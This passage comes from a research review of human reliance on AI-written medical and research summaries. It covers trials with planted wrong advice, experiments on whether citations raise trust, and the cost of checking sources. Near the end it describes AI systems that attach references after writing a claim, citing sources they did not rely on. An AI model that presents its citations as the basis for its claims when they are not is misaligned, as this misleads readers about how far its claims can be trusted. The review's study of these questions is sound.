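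These measures fit research summaries imperfectly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that in 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed, participants answered once before seeing the advice and again afterward, but a physician often asks a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, add that most studies assume that the truth is known and that the output is either wholly right or wholly wrong, whereas a summary can be partly right.

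When a summary gives a number, researchers can measure its influence on a reader with the *weight of advice*, which is the change in the reader's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the summary's. A physician who first guesses 10%, reads 20% in the summary and settles on 17% gives the summary a weight of 0.7. Whether 0.7 is too much depends on how reliable the summary and the first guess are.

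### Accepting a claim that turns out to be wrong

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that overreliance is commonly defined as accepting an output that is wrong. Suppose a physician accepts 200 claims, each 95% likely to be right, in decisions where acting is justified if a claim is at least 40% likely to be right and checking isn't worthwhile. About ten will be wrong, and each counts as overreliance under this definition, even though the physician had no better policy. Rejecting all 200 would have avoided these cases but led to about 190 cases of under-reliance.

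Fok and Weld call this way of judging *outcome-graded*. They object that nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the result is in, and that identical decisions can be judged differently. If a bank's AI gives the same advice on two indistinguishable loan applicants, and one repays while the other defaults, following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which means following the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging by whether the user achieved their goal. That suits open-ended tasks, where no output is simply correct, but bad luck can still make a reasonable decision count as overreliance.

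A reader's strategy for relying on summaries is hard to judge because the expected accuracy depends on what the reader took into account. A physician might defend accepting a false claim about a rare disease by citing the tool's 95% average accuracy, when a moment's thought would have suggested that the tool does worse on rare diseases. We can judge such cases partly by whether checking was worthwhile. If an easy check would have exposed the error and the stakes justified it, the physician relied on the tool too much, even though the 95% average was correct.

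By that standard, Skitka's students over-relied on their decision aid, even though it was generally accurate, because they could have caught its errors by glancing at the rest of the screen. A reader who accepts the same proportion of false claims from an unsourced summary may not be over-relying on it, if finding the studies would take an afternoon and little depends on the answer.

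## Do practitioners weigh AI summaries as the model predicts?

The closest test of how practitioners weigh AI-written accounts of research is a 2026 survey in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which Yesil (2026) describes in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*. Twenty emergency medicine and trauma surgery physicians from four German hospitals each read four medical abstracts written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest gave plausible explanations for claims the researchers knew to be false. The physicians said whether they would act on each abstract.

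| | Would act | Would not act |
|---|---|---|
| True abstracts | 31 | 9 |
| False abstracts | 23 | 17 |

The physicians would have acted on 78% of the true abstracts and 58% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.35. If half of the abstracts are false, learning that a physician would act on one raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 57%. If 90% are true, the probability rises only from 90% to 92%. A hospital that relied on physicians to catch false summaries would gain little protection, at least with abstracts like these.

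The physicians rated true and false abstracts similarly. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.15 for true abstracts and 2.88 for false ones, while precision averaged 3.15 and 2.93. The scores for structure and grammar were almost identical, and none of the four differences was statistically significant.

Abstracts that the physicians would act on scored higher than the rest for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar. Yesil concludes that persuasive writing drove the decisions, but the ratings can't establish that, because the same physicians gave the ratings and made the decisions. Someone who believes an abstract will probably also rate it as accurate and well structured. To test whether structure sways physicians, researchers would have to present the same claim in both good and bad prose. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes people more likely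 to accept wrong output.

### What 80 judgments can show

The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 0.98 to 1.85. A ratio of 0.98 would mean the physicians could not tell true abstracts from false ones. At 1.85, a physician's approval would still raise the colleague's confidence that an abstract is true only from 50% to 65%. The survey therefore doesn't settle whether these physicians could tell the difference at all, but it is fairly good evidence that they could not do it well with these abstracts.

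The result is weaker evidence about other abstracts because it depends on which falsehoods the researchers chose. Hardly any physician would act on a claim that a vitamin cures septic shock within an hour, but nearly all might accept an abstract that reported a 20% reduction when the trial found 12%. The interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it treats the 80 judgments as independent observations.

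Half of the abstracts were false, probably a much higher share than physicians expect to see. Someone who assumes that most abstracts are true, and who would act at 60% confidence, will accept nearly any abstract that doesn't look odd. That policy can be sensible at work and still do badly in the survey. The likelihood ratio is more informative here than the number of false abstracts accepted, because it wouldn't change if fewer abstracts were false, as long as the physicians kept the same standards.

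The survey also cannot show that physicians trust AI-written text more than human-written text, because GPT-5 wrote all the abstracts. The physicians might have accepted just as many false claims from a human author. They also reported only what they intended to do. With a real patient, some might have looked for the study or asked a colleague, while others might have had even less time to think.

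### Errors in other AI-written text

Junior clinicians did worse when they had to find the errors themselves. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that gave junior clinicians medical information from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none.

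The German physicians rejected 43% of the false abstracts, a much higher rate than clinicians achieved in detecting hallucinations, but the two tasks differ. To detect a hallucination, a clinician has to recognise that a particular statement is wrong, whereas a physician can reject a false abstract for the wrong reason or from general caution. The German physicians also rejected 23% of the true abstracts.

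The clinicians were no better at detecting false statements when the clinical stakes were higher. They may have tried harder and still failed, since rereading a statement doesn't help someone who lacks the knowledge to recognise that it's false.

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports that doctors also missed some AI errors in summaries of their own patients' care before the summaries reached patients. A discharge summary should be easier to check than a research summary, because the hospital holds the patient's record.

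The closest evidence about researchers is Islam and colleagues' survey of stated intentions. The system they tested, CoSLR, drafts research questions and search terms, analyses the selected papers, and writes a literature review. It has three mandatory checkpoints, where the user approves the search, chooses the papers and validates the report. The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, watched a short video about the system and used it for about 15 minutes.

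On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 participants rated their trust in unchecked output at 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. The average was 3.02, so the group as a whole was neutral. But a checkpoint protects a review only if the person responsible for it checks the output, and a third of the participants saw little need for more checking.

In fifteen minutes, the participants saw little evidence of how accurate the system was. Their trust had to rest mostly on what Lee and See call process (here, what the video had told them about the method) and purpose (what the system was for). Some of it may have reflected their general attitude to AI. Participants who trusted unchecked output more also tended to expect the system to save them more time (rank correlation 0.30). None of them had completed a full review with it, so Islam and colleagues suspect that the time estimates partly measure enthusiasm.

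### Wrong advice about patients

Experiments on diagnosis can measure reliance more directly, because researchers can plant wrong advice and see whether physicians follow it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the usual reference works and recommendations from ChatGPT.

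Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
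|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the physicians with flawed advice must have diagnosed about 62% of the other three correctly, against about 90% in the comparison group. That is a large drop, but physicians still usually reached the right diagnosis when the recommendation was wrong, in some cases perhaps because they never looked at it.

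The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of help that right advice would have given. Every participant had the AI training, so the trial also can't show whether training affected automation bias, although Ashoo interprets it as showing no effect. Untrained physicians might have done worse, or they might have consulted ChatGPT less and avoided some of the errors.

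*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compares experienced and inexperienced clinicians. Participants made 62.5% of diagnoses correctly when an AI decision aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Inexperienced clinicians stood to gain the most from the aid, and the effect of right and wrong advice depended on whether a clinician had completed training.

Clinicians in the autism study tended to be more confident with the aid than without it, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). Their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy, so a clinician may feel surer after reading advice without knowing any better whether it is right.

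*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary care, found no sign that physicians simply adopt what a model writes. It compared the clinical notes of specialists who had a chatbot's assistance with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

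They somewhat overstate the case in calling this compelling evidence against direct adoption. A specialist who copied a correct assessment might write much the same note as one who reached it independently. We would also expect indistinguishable notes if specialists ignored the chatbot, even when it had something useful to add.

### Good advice that physicians do not use

Physicians can benefit little from using a language model, even one that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use a language model along with conventional resources, and the rest had only the conventional resources.

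Physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and took slightly less time per case (519 seconds against 565). Neither difference was statistically significant. When the researchers gave the cases to the model alone, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, about eight times the 2-point difference between the two groups of physicians.

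Some of this is probably under-reliance, since a physician who has settled on a diagnosis may read a better one and dismiss it. But physicians who wrote poor prompts may never have seen the model's best answers, in which case they didn't underweight them. The scoring could also have favoured the model, because it gave credit for naming the findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model can list at length and a physician may not bother to write down.

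*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from a model when they have AI-literacy training or when the workflow encourages collaboration. If training mainly makes physicians rely on a model more, it would help them when the model is right and hurt them when it is wrong. This explanation would fit both Goh and colleagues' result and the trial of deliberately wrong advice, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to establish it. A direct test would give right and wrong advice to both trained and untrained physicians.

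Physicians also stop using tools for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a prospective trial in emergency care in which doctors stopped using an accurate AI tool as they tired. A tool that requires extra clicks takes time from a doctor's other tasks, so raising doctors' trust in it would not necessarily keep them using it at the end of a shift.

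Errors are another cause. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, mostly of clinicians working with AI. Some found that clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations, and others that they dismissed alerts or were reluctant to adopt a system. Two reported that trust collapsed after people saw an AI system make errors, even though it was performing within expected bounds.

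Whether such a collapse is a mistake depends on what the clinicians knew. If a physician knows that a tool is wrong one time in ten, the first error is no reason to trust it less. A physician who believed the tool was almost never wrong should trust it somewhat less, but abandoning a useful tool after one error would still usually be an overreaction.

High stakes may also make clinicians more reluctant to rely on AI. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 intensive-care and emergency clinicians at an American health system. Of these, 75% said they would trust an AI recommendation for stable patients on a ward, compared with 47% for patients whose condition was deteriorating and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care.

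Dzindolet and colleagues conjectured that high stakes make under-reliance worse, and these answers are consistent with that. But the clinicians may have been right to trust AI less with critically ill patients, if those cases are also harder for AI. The survey used hypothetical situations and did not measure any system's accuracy, so it does not show whether the clinicians' lower trust was justified caution or under-reliance. Only 22 of the respondents had used AI in clinical practice.

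### Does an AI label lower trust?

A reader might discount a summary simply because a machine wrote it, though the text itself may give little reason to. In *Comparison of Medical Research Abstracts Written by Surgical Trainees and Senior Surgeons*, expert surgeons graded and ranked ten abstracts by trainees, senior surgeons and language models without knowing who had written which. Their grades and ranks did not differ significantly between the groups, but a test with only ten abstracts could have missed a real difference.

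To measure the effect of a label, researchers have to separate what a model wrote from what readers believe it wrote. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) examines both in a survey experiment on research abstracts, with readers who have expertise in machine learning. In the experiment on medical advice that Sánchez reviewed, labelling wrong advice as AI-generated protected physicians no better than attributing it to a human expert. This is some evidence against a strong general discounting of AI advice, but the result concerns wrong advice, and a physician who followed wrong AI advice might still have ignored correct AI advice.

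If readers discount text labelled as AI-written, they may be right to, because models often broaden a study's conclusions, which is a reason to give their summaries less weight than an expert's. The same discount would be under-reliance on tasks that the model does well. A suitable experiment would give professionals the same summary under two labels, record how far each group revised its estimate, and compare the revisions with the accuracy of summaries from each source.

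### From diagnosis to research summaries

Most of the evidence on professionals concerns patient care rather than research literature. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 involved diagnosis. The others covered screening, treatment decisions and administrative work, and the review has no separate category for reading accounts of research. Only 57 studies measured trust. Of those, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and 6 measured how well trust matched the system's performance.

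A physician who receives a diagnostic recommendation also has a description of the patient. If ChatGPT suggests pneumonia and the chest X-ray is clear, the physician has a reason to doubt it. An unsourced summary comes with no comparable evidence, so the physician can check its claims only against what they already know. Overreliance on false claims may therefore be worse with summaries than with diagnoses, and the German physicians' weak discrimination is consistent with this.

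Findings of under-reliance among physicians may apply less well to readers of AI summaries. Physicians often form their own diagnosis before they read a recommendation, and a preference for their own answers may partly explain why the physicians studied by Goh and colleagues benefited less than they could have. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar literature often has no prior answer. A specialist with a firm view of the field, however, is in much the same position as a physician with a settled diagnosis.

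The studies of diagnosis show that trained professionals sometimes follow wrong advice from a language model when they are free to ignore it. They also suggest that professionals fail to benefit from good advice. People who are poor at telling good advice from bad would make both mistakes.

None of these experiments and surveys focused on policy analysts. An analyst who moves from housing to drug policy within a month may know less about each literature than a clinician knows about their specialty, which would make false summaries harder to recognise. But an analyst may have more time to look for the underlying studies, so applying the physicians' acceptance rates to analysts would be risky.

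### The first four predictions

*The prediction that a good record reduces checking is untested for summaries.* None of these studies gave some readers a summarising tool with a good record and others a tool with a poor one. The CoSLR survey adds to the doubt about whether people need to see a good record, since a third of its participants were willing to skip further checking after 15 minutes. The emergency-care trial complicates the claim that busy people check less. Accepting a summary is easiest when it is already on the screen, but if a doctor has to open a separate tool, it is easier to do without it. A test of this prediction should therefore record how often people consult the tool as well as how often they check it.

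The prediction that readers miss omitted studies more often than false statements is untested. The junior clinicians detected only 16% of false statements, but there is no matching figure for omissions. At that rate, even if readers noticed no omissions at all, the gap would be just 16 percentage points, which a small study could easily miss. Researchers would need to plant some false statements that a knowledgeable reader has a fair chance of catching, and leave out studies that the same reader could be expected to know.

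The evidence partly supports the prediction that one exposed error lowers trust broadly. The two studies of clinicians whose trust collapsed support the claim that people can lose a great deal of trust after seeing errors. But both concerned AI in healthcare generally, and neither shows that an error in a summary on one topic lowers trust in summaries on another. Researchers could test this by showing physicians a tool's false figure about hospital discharge programmes, then measuring how much weight they give the same tool's summaries of drug trials. If their trust fell only for discharge programmes, that would count against the prediction and show high functional specificity.

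*The prediction that self-confident experts rely less on AI is untested for summaries, and the indirect evidence is mixed.* In the mammography experiment, experienced radiologists followed fewer wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones, as predicted. In the CoSLR survey, however, researchers' trust in unchecked output did not differ detectably from other participants' (p = 0.38). Neither result settles the question, because experienced radiologists and researchers are not necessarily self-confident. The survey also had only 63 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The autism study suggests that AI advice can raise clinicians' confidence, so a test of the prediction would need to measure confidence before participants see the summary.

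## Does showing sources correct misplaced trust?

A reference can make a summary look well researched even if nobody opens it, and it can also give the reader something to check. If the chatbot had put an author and a year after its 20% figure, the physician might have believed the figure more readily, or might have opened the trial and found that it reported 12%. The fifth prediction, that surface cues govern trust where readers cannot see performance, concerns the first of these effects. Designers who add references to correct misplaced trust are relying on readers to open them.

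### Right and wrong answers, with and without sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults, recruited online, answered factual questions with the help of "Theta", an invented AI system. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). The researchers used 12 questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and each participant saw eight of them.

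Theta got four of the eight right and four wrong. In each set of four, it gave one answer alone, one with a paragraph of explanation, one with three links to sources, and one with both the explanation and the links. Participants could open the links but were told not to search for themselves, and they weren't told whether Theta's answers were right.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
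|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

A negative difference means participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is probably due to the choice of questions, because when most people get a question wrong, the wrong answer tends to look more plausible. The changes from row to row are therefore more informative than the differences themselves.

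Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

But AI summaries usually come as prose with references, as in the last row. There, participants agreed with 76.9% of the wrong answers, almost the same as the 78.2% for bare answers. When Theta was wrong, participants' average confidence in their own answer rose from 4.92 out of 7 after a bare answer to 5.61 after an explanation with sources. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 26%.

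Whether to leave out the explanation depends on how often the system is right. In this experiment, where Theta was right half the time, participants answered 52.6% of the questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with both, barely better than chance. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and the agreement rates had stayed the same, they would have scored about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both, because with a system that accurate, people lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. Copying every answer would have given them 90%.

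Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's people, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants could have noticed this with rough division, without clicking on anything. They still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

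### Citations as a surface cue

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when a participant hovered over it. Some participants got relevant pages, which a Google search had found after ChatGPT wrote the answer. Others got pages picked at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

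Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though valid ones raised it more. After adjusting for participants' age, politics and other characteristics, they estimate that valid citations added 0.39 points. Their figures imply that random ones added only about 0.13, and they report no test of whether that effect could be due to chance.

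The gap between valid and random citations is also hard to explain, because the two looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them. Participants did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. To produce the whole gap, they would have had to rate the answers whose random citations they checked nearly three points lower, but those answers averaged 7.55, not far below the rest. Some of the gap is probably chance, especially as the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent. It seems safer to conclude that a number in brackets raised trust by a few tenths of a point, and that participants usually did not know which source it referred to.

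Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may have exposed problems, but the experiment can't establish this because participants chose when to check. Ding and colleagues expected doubt to lead to checking instead, since someone who doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. Some questions may also prompt both doubt and checking. Participants rated their trust after checking, but they could have had doubts beforehand. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to open the citations.

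Participants who found a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less. This is weak evidence against the third prediction, that one exposed error lowers trust broadly, because few participants found such a citation and an irrelevant link is a less serious error than a false claim.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that links raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented. They also found that showing the system's confidence lowered trust, whether that confidence was high or low. This may be because it reminds people that the answer could be wrong.

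*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which each of 5,151 American adults saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and most versions included an indication of confidence, icons for sources, or both. These additions slightly affected participants' first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever version they saw.

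Missing sources can also make people doubt an answer. Twenty-nine of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no sources. But they also saw answers with links, so a missing link stood out. A physician whose chatbot never gives references has no such contrast to prompt suspicion.

These results partly support the fifth prediction. Citations and labels affected trust when people could not tell whether an answer was right, and the effect of labels vanished when they could. But the effects were too small to justify the word "govern". Content also mattered, because contradictions made people less likely to agree with Theta. None of these experiments used research summaries, and none varied fluent prose, exact percentages or familiar brands, which the prediction also names.

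### The cost of checking

Sources made Kim and colleagues' participants somewhat more discerning, but mainly made Ding and colleagues' participants more trusting. One likely reason is that Theta's links led to real, relevant pages, which tended to contain the right answer, whereas many of Ding and colleagues' participants could see only a wrong web address. The studies also measured different things. Ding and colleagues asked about trust but did not record whether ChatGPT's answers were correct, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

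When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not. Participants who had no sources to open were right 19.5% of the time. People who open sources may be more careful in other ways, so what they read may not explain the whole difference. But 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted it, a check that only works if the links are real.

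Most participants got little of this benefit, because 189 of the 308 never opened a source. Participants opened sources for about 27% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, so those who did check were not focusing on the answers that most needed it.

People seem equally reluctant to check the sources of real chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of any system tested. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues had 20 people use Copilot in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants did not feel a need to check them.

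Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) explain this reluctance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the expected gain, and often decide to accept the answer unchecked. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier. Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The rule for the hospital's decision about a librarian's search also weighed effort against gain, but here the weighing describes how people behave.

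The account fits Kim and colleagues' experiment well. Participants took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a source, and at their pay of roughly $14.70 an hour, a minute was worth about 25 cents. They received the same $3.75 however many answers they got right, so someone who wanted to finish quickly had little reason to open a source.

If the account is right, people should look at evidence more often when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put it one click away, in the window where participants were already working. They asked 208 people to imagine publishing verdicts on claims, for example that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and boxes that opened the two documents behind the verdict.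 They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

In this fact-checking study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened one. In Kim and colleagues' study, only 15% opened a source every time they could, and 61% never did. The fact-checkers were also much better at telling whether a verdict was correct. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, a difference of 38 points.

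Part of the contrast must come from the tasks. Kim and colleagues chose questions on which intuition usually fails, while the fact-checkers had to judge whether the AI was usable, which encourages scrutiny. The fact-checkers could also choose more research without penalty. Outside an experiment, they would have delayed about a quarter of the correct verdicts. Because every participant had access to the documents, we can't tell from the study how people would have done without them.

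One group's results suggest more directly that the documents helped. A third of the participants saw no explanation of the verdict, and the certainty percentage couldn't help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones because the researchers had made high certainty equally common for both. These participants had only the documents and their own knowledge to judge by, yet they used correct verdicts 37 points more often than incorrect ones.

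Explanations also affected how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups given one of two kinds of explanation. Warren and colleagues assigned participants to the groups at random, so this is good evidence that people can rely on an explanation instead of reading the documents. Participants who received explanations did not follow more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents, which left less to check. Theta's explanations, by contrast, gave supporting details without tying them to particular passages.

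Doubt should also make people check sources more, because they expect to gain more from checking. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) tested this in a pilot study with six participants. A chatbot answered quiz questions, half of them correctly, and sometimes added "I'm not sure". Each answer linked to either a page that supported it or an unrelated one. Participants opened the link for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they adopted 57.8% of the answers with a supporting page and 16.1% of those with an unrelated page.

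The effect is in the direction the account predicts, but six people are far too few to establish its size, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Participants adopted 55% of all answers with unrelated pages, checked or not. If the percentages are simple averages over answers, participants must have adopted about 99% of the unchecked answers with unrelated pages but only about 62% of the unchecked answers with supporting pages, although they had no reason to prefer the answers with unrelated pages.

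Sohn and colleagues also measured whether people adopted an answer, but not whether they were right to. An answer can be true even if its link is unrelated, so someone who rejects every answer with a bad link will reject some true ones. Similarly, the physician would be wrong to conclude from an invented reference that discharge programmes don't work.

The effort of checking explains less about what happens after someone opens a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who had opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. They may have skimmed, opened the least useful of the three links, or misread what they found. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. When ChatGPT gave sources, these participants opened them much more often, 64% of the time, possibly because someone was watching. In 4 of the 30 cases where they opened sources, they still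 agreed with a wrong answer.

People who check an AI's answers may also learn less than they think. Seymour and colleagues found that participants who wanted to verify Copilot's answers often went to the same sources Copilot had used. Checking those sources can show whether Copilot misreported them, but not whether they are wrong or what other sources contain.

### From lay users to practitioners

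The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public with nothing at stake, and none of the experiments gave practitioners the same research summary with and without sources. A physician about to propose a discharge programme has more to lose from a wrong figure, so should have more reason to check it.

Higher stakes do not always lead people to check. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren, Eser and colleagues, 39% said important or high-stakes subjects motivated them to double-check AI-generated information. But the fact-checking study cites an earlier experiment in which people opened links only about 7% of the time, even though the questions were about health. Survey respondents may overstate how much they check, or they may have been thinking of health decisions that affected them personally, unlike the questions in an experiment.

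Checking a reference also takes more effort for some practitioners than for others. A specialist in hospital discharge may recognise a trial by its authors and remember, without opening the paper, that it enrolled only patients over 75. A policy analyst who is new to the subject and has no library access may find only an abstract that omits the figure being checked. But recognising a well-known trial can also lead a reader to accept a false claim about its results.

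The closest evidence on professionals concerns researchers, who seem to accept references by default. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones. Of 75 authors, 13 said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. In interviews for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), reviewers said they presumed citations were sound unless something made them doubt it. Several had recently become more watchful as AI-generated references spread.

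These are small samples and self-reports, but they fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that most invented references in preprints survived into the journal versions.

Reviewing someone else's paper is a poor model for using a summary at work. A reviewer faces dozens of references and gains little by opening any one of them. A physician may need only one figure and will have to defend it to colleagues. If people check sources when the benefit seems worth the effort, the physician would check that figure more often than a reviewer would, but might not check the summary's other claims at all.

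Researchers could test the effect of sources directly by giving physicians and policy analysts the same summary in three forms: without references, with references, and with links to the supporting passages. Some figures in the summary would be wrong, and the researchers would record which sources participants opened and how far they changed their estimates. Some references should be to real studies that do not support the claims, because a practitioner who checks only that a study exists will miss those errors.

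## Where does the model fail when the system cannot show its evidence?

A physician reading an unsourced summary has no reference to open, even if they want to, so they have to judge the claim without the kind of information that Lee and Moray's plant operators had. How serious this is depends partly on why the evidence is missing.

### Three ways for evidence to go missing

The chatbot's 20% figure may come only from its training. In that case, there is no source to retrieve, because the model's parameters reflect a great many texts, and usually even the developer cannot tell which of them produced the figure.

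The chatbot may instead have found a trial and written from it without showing it. In that case the evidence exists, and the developer could reveal it by changing the display. The physician can't tell which happened, because a model can produce identical text from a retrieved document and from memory (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026).

A system can also write the 20% first and attach a reference afterwards, which researchers call post-rationalisation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model relied on. In its experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They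 also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model they started from, and one was slightly worse.

Even if an unfaithful reference leads to a trial that did report 20%, it is weak evidence of what the trials found as a whole. Suppose the true average reduction is 11%, and each of the 17 trials in Cochrane's analysis has an independent one-in-four chance of reporting at least 20%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99%, so a system that looks for support after writing the figure would nearly always find some.

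### Four assumptions about users

Lee and See's account of how trust develops relies on at least four assumptions, though they don't label them as assumptions. All four hold fairly well for an autopilot.

*Users can see whether outputs were right.* A pilot who sets an autopilot to hold 10,000 feet can check the altimeter. People don't always use such feedback in time. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew discovered that its navigation system had malfunctioned only when the ship ran aground, after drifting off course for 24 hours.

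The physician may never find out, even after acting on the summary. Suppose the hospital discharges 500 patients a year and 125 of them are normally readmitted. A programme that cut readmissions by 20% would prevent 25 of these, while Cochrane's 11% would mean preventing about 14. Chance alone makes the number of readmissions change by about 13 from one year to the next (one standard deviation), so the physician could not tell from a year of results which effect the programme had. For the readmission summary, this assumption fails completely unless the physician runs a separate search, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

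This failure is unusual for a tool that gathers information. Lee and See note that an operator can observe how an automatic pump controller performs only by letting it run the pump, whereas someone whose software marks possible targets can compare the marks with the scene itself. An unsourced summary also gathers information, but the reader sees only its claims and can't compare them with the evidence.

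*The display carries information about the system's state.* An autopilot's display shows which mode is on, and an alarm sounds if it disconnects. Less formal signs can also help. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge the furnace by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable working without those signs. In an experiment they cite, researchers used brightness to show how reliable each source was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones.

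The chatbot shows the reader only its prose, and the sentence about the 20% reads the same whether a thousand pages support it or none do. The assumption therefore fails completely for the chatbot's paragraph. It fails only partly for chatbots in general, because some show that they are searching or say that the evidence is thin. Saying so helps if they do it more often when the evidence is thin than when it is strong.

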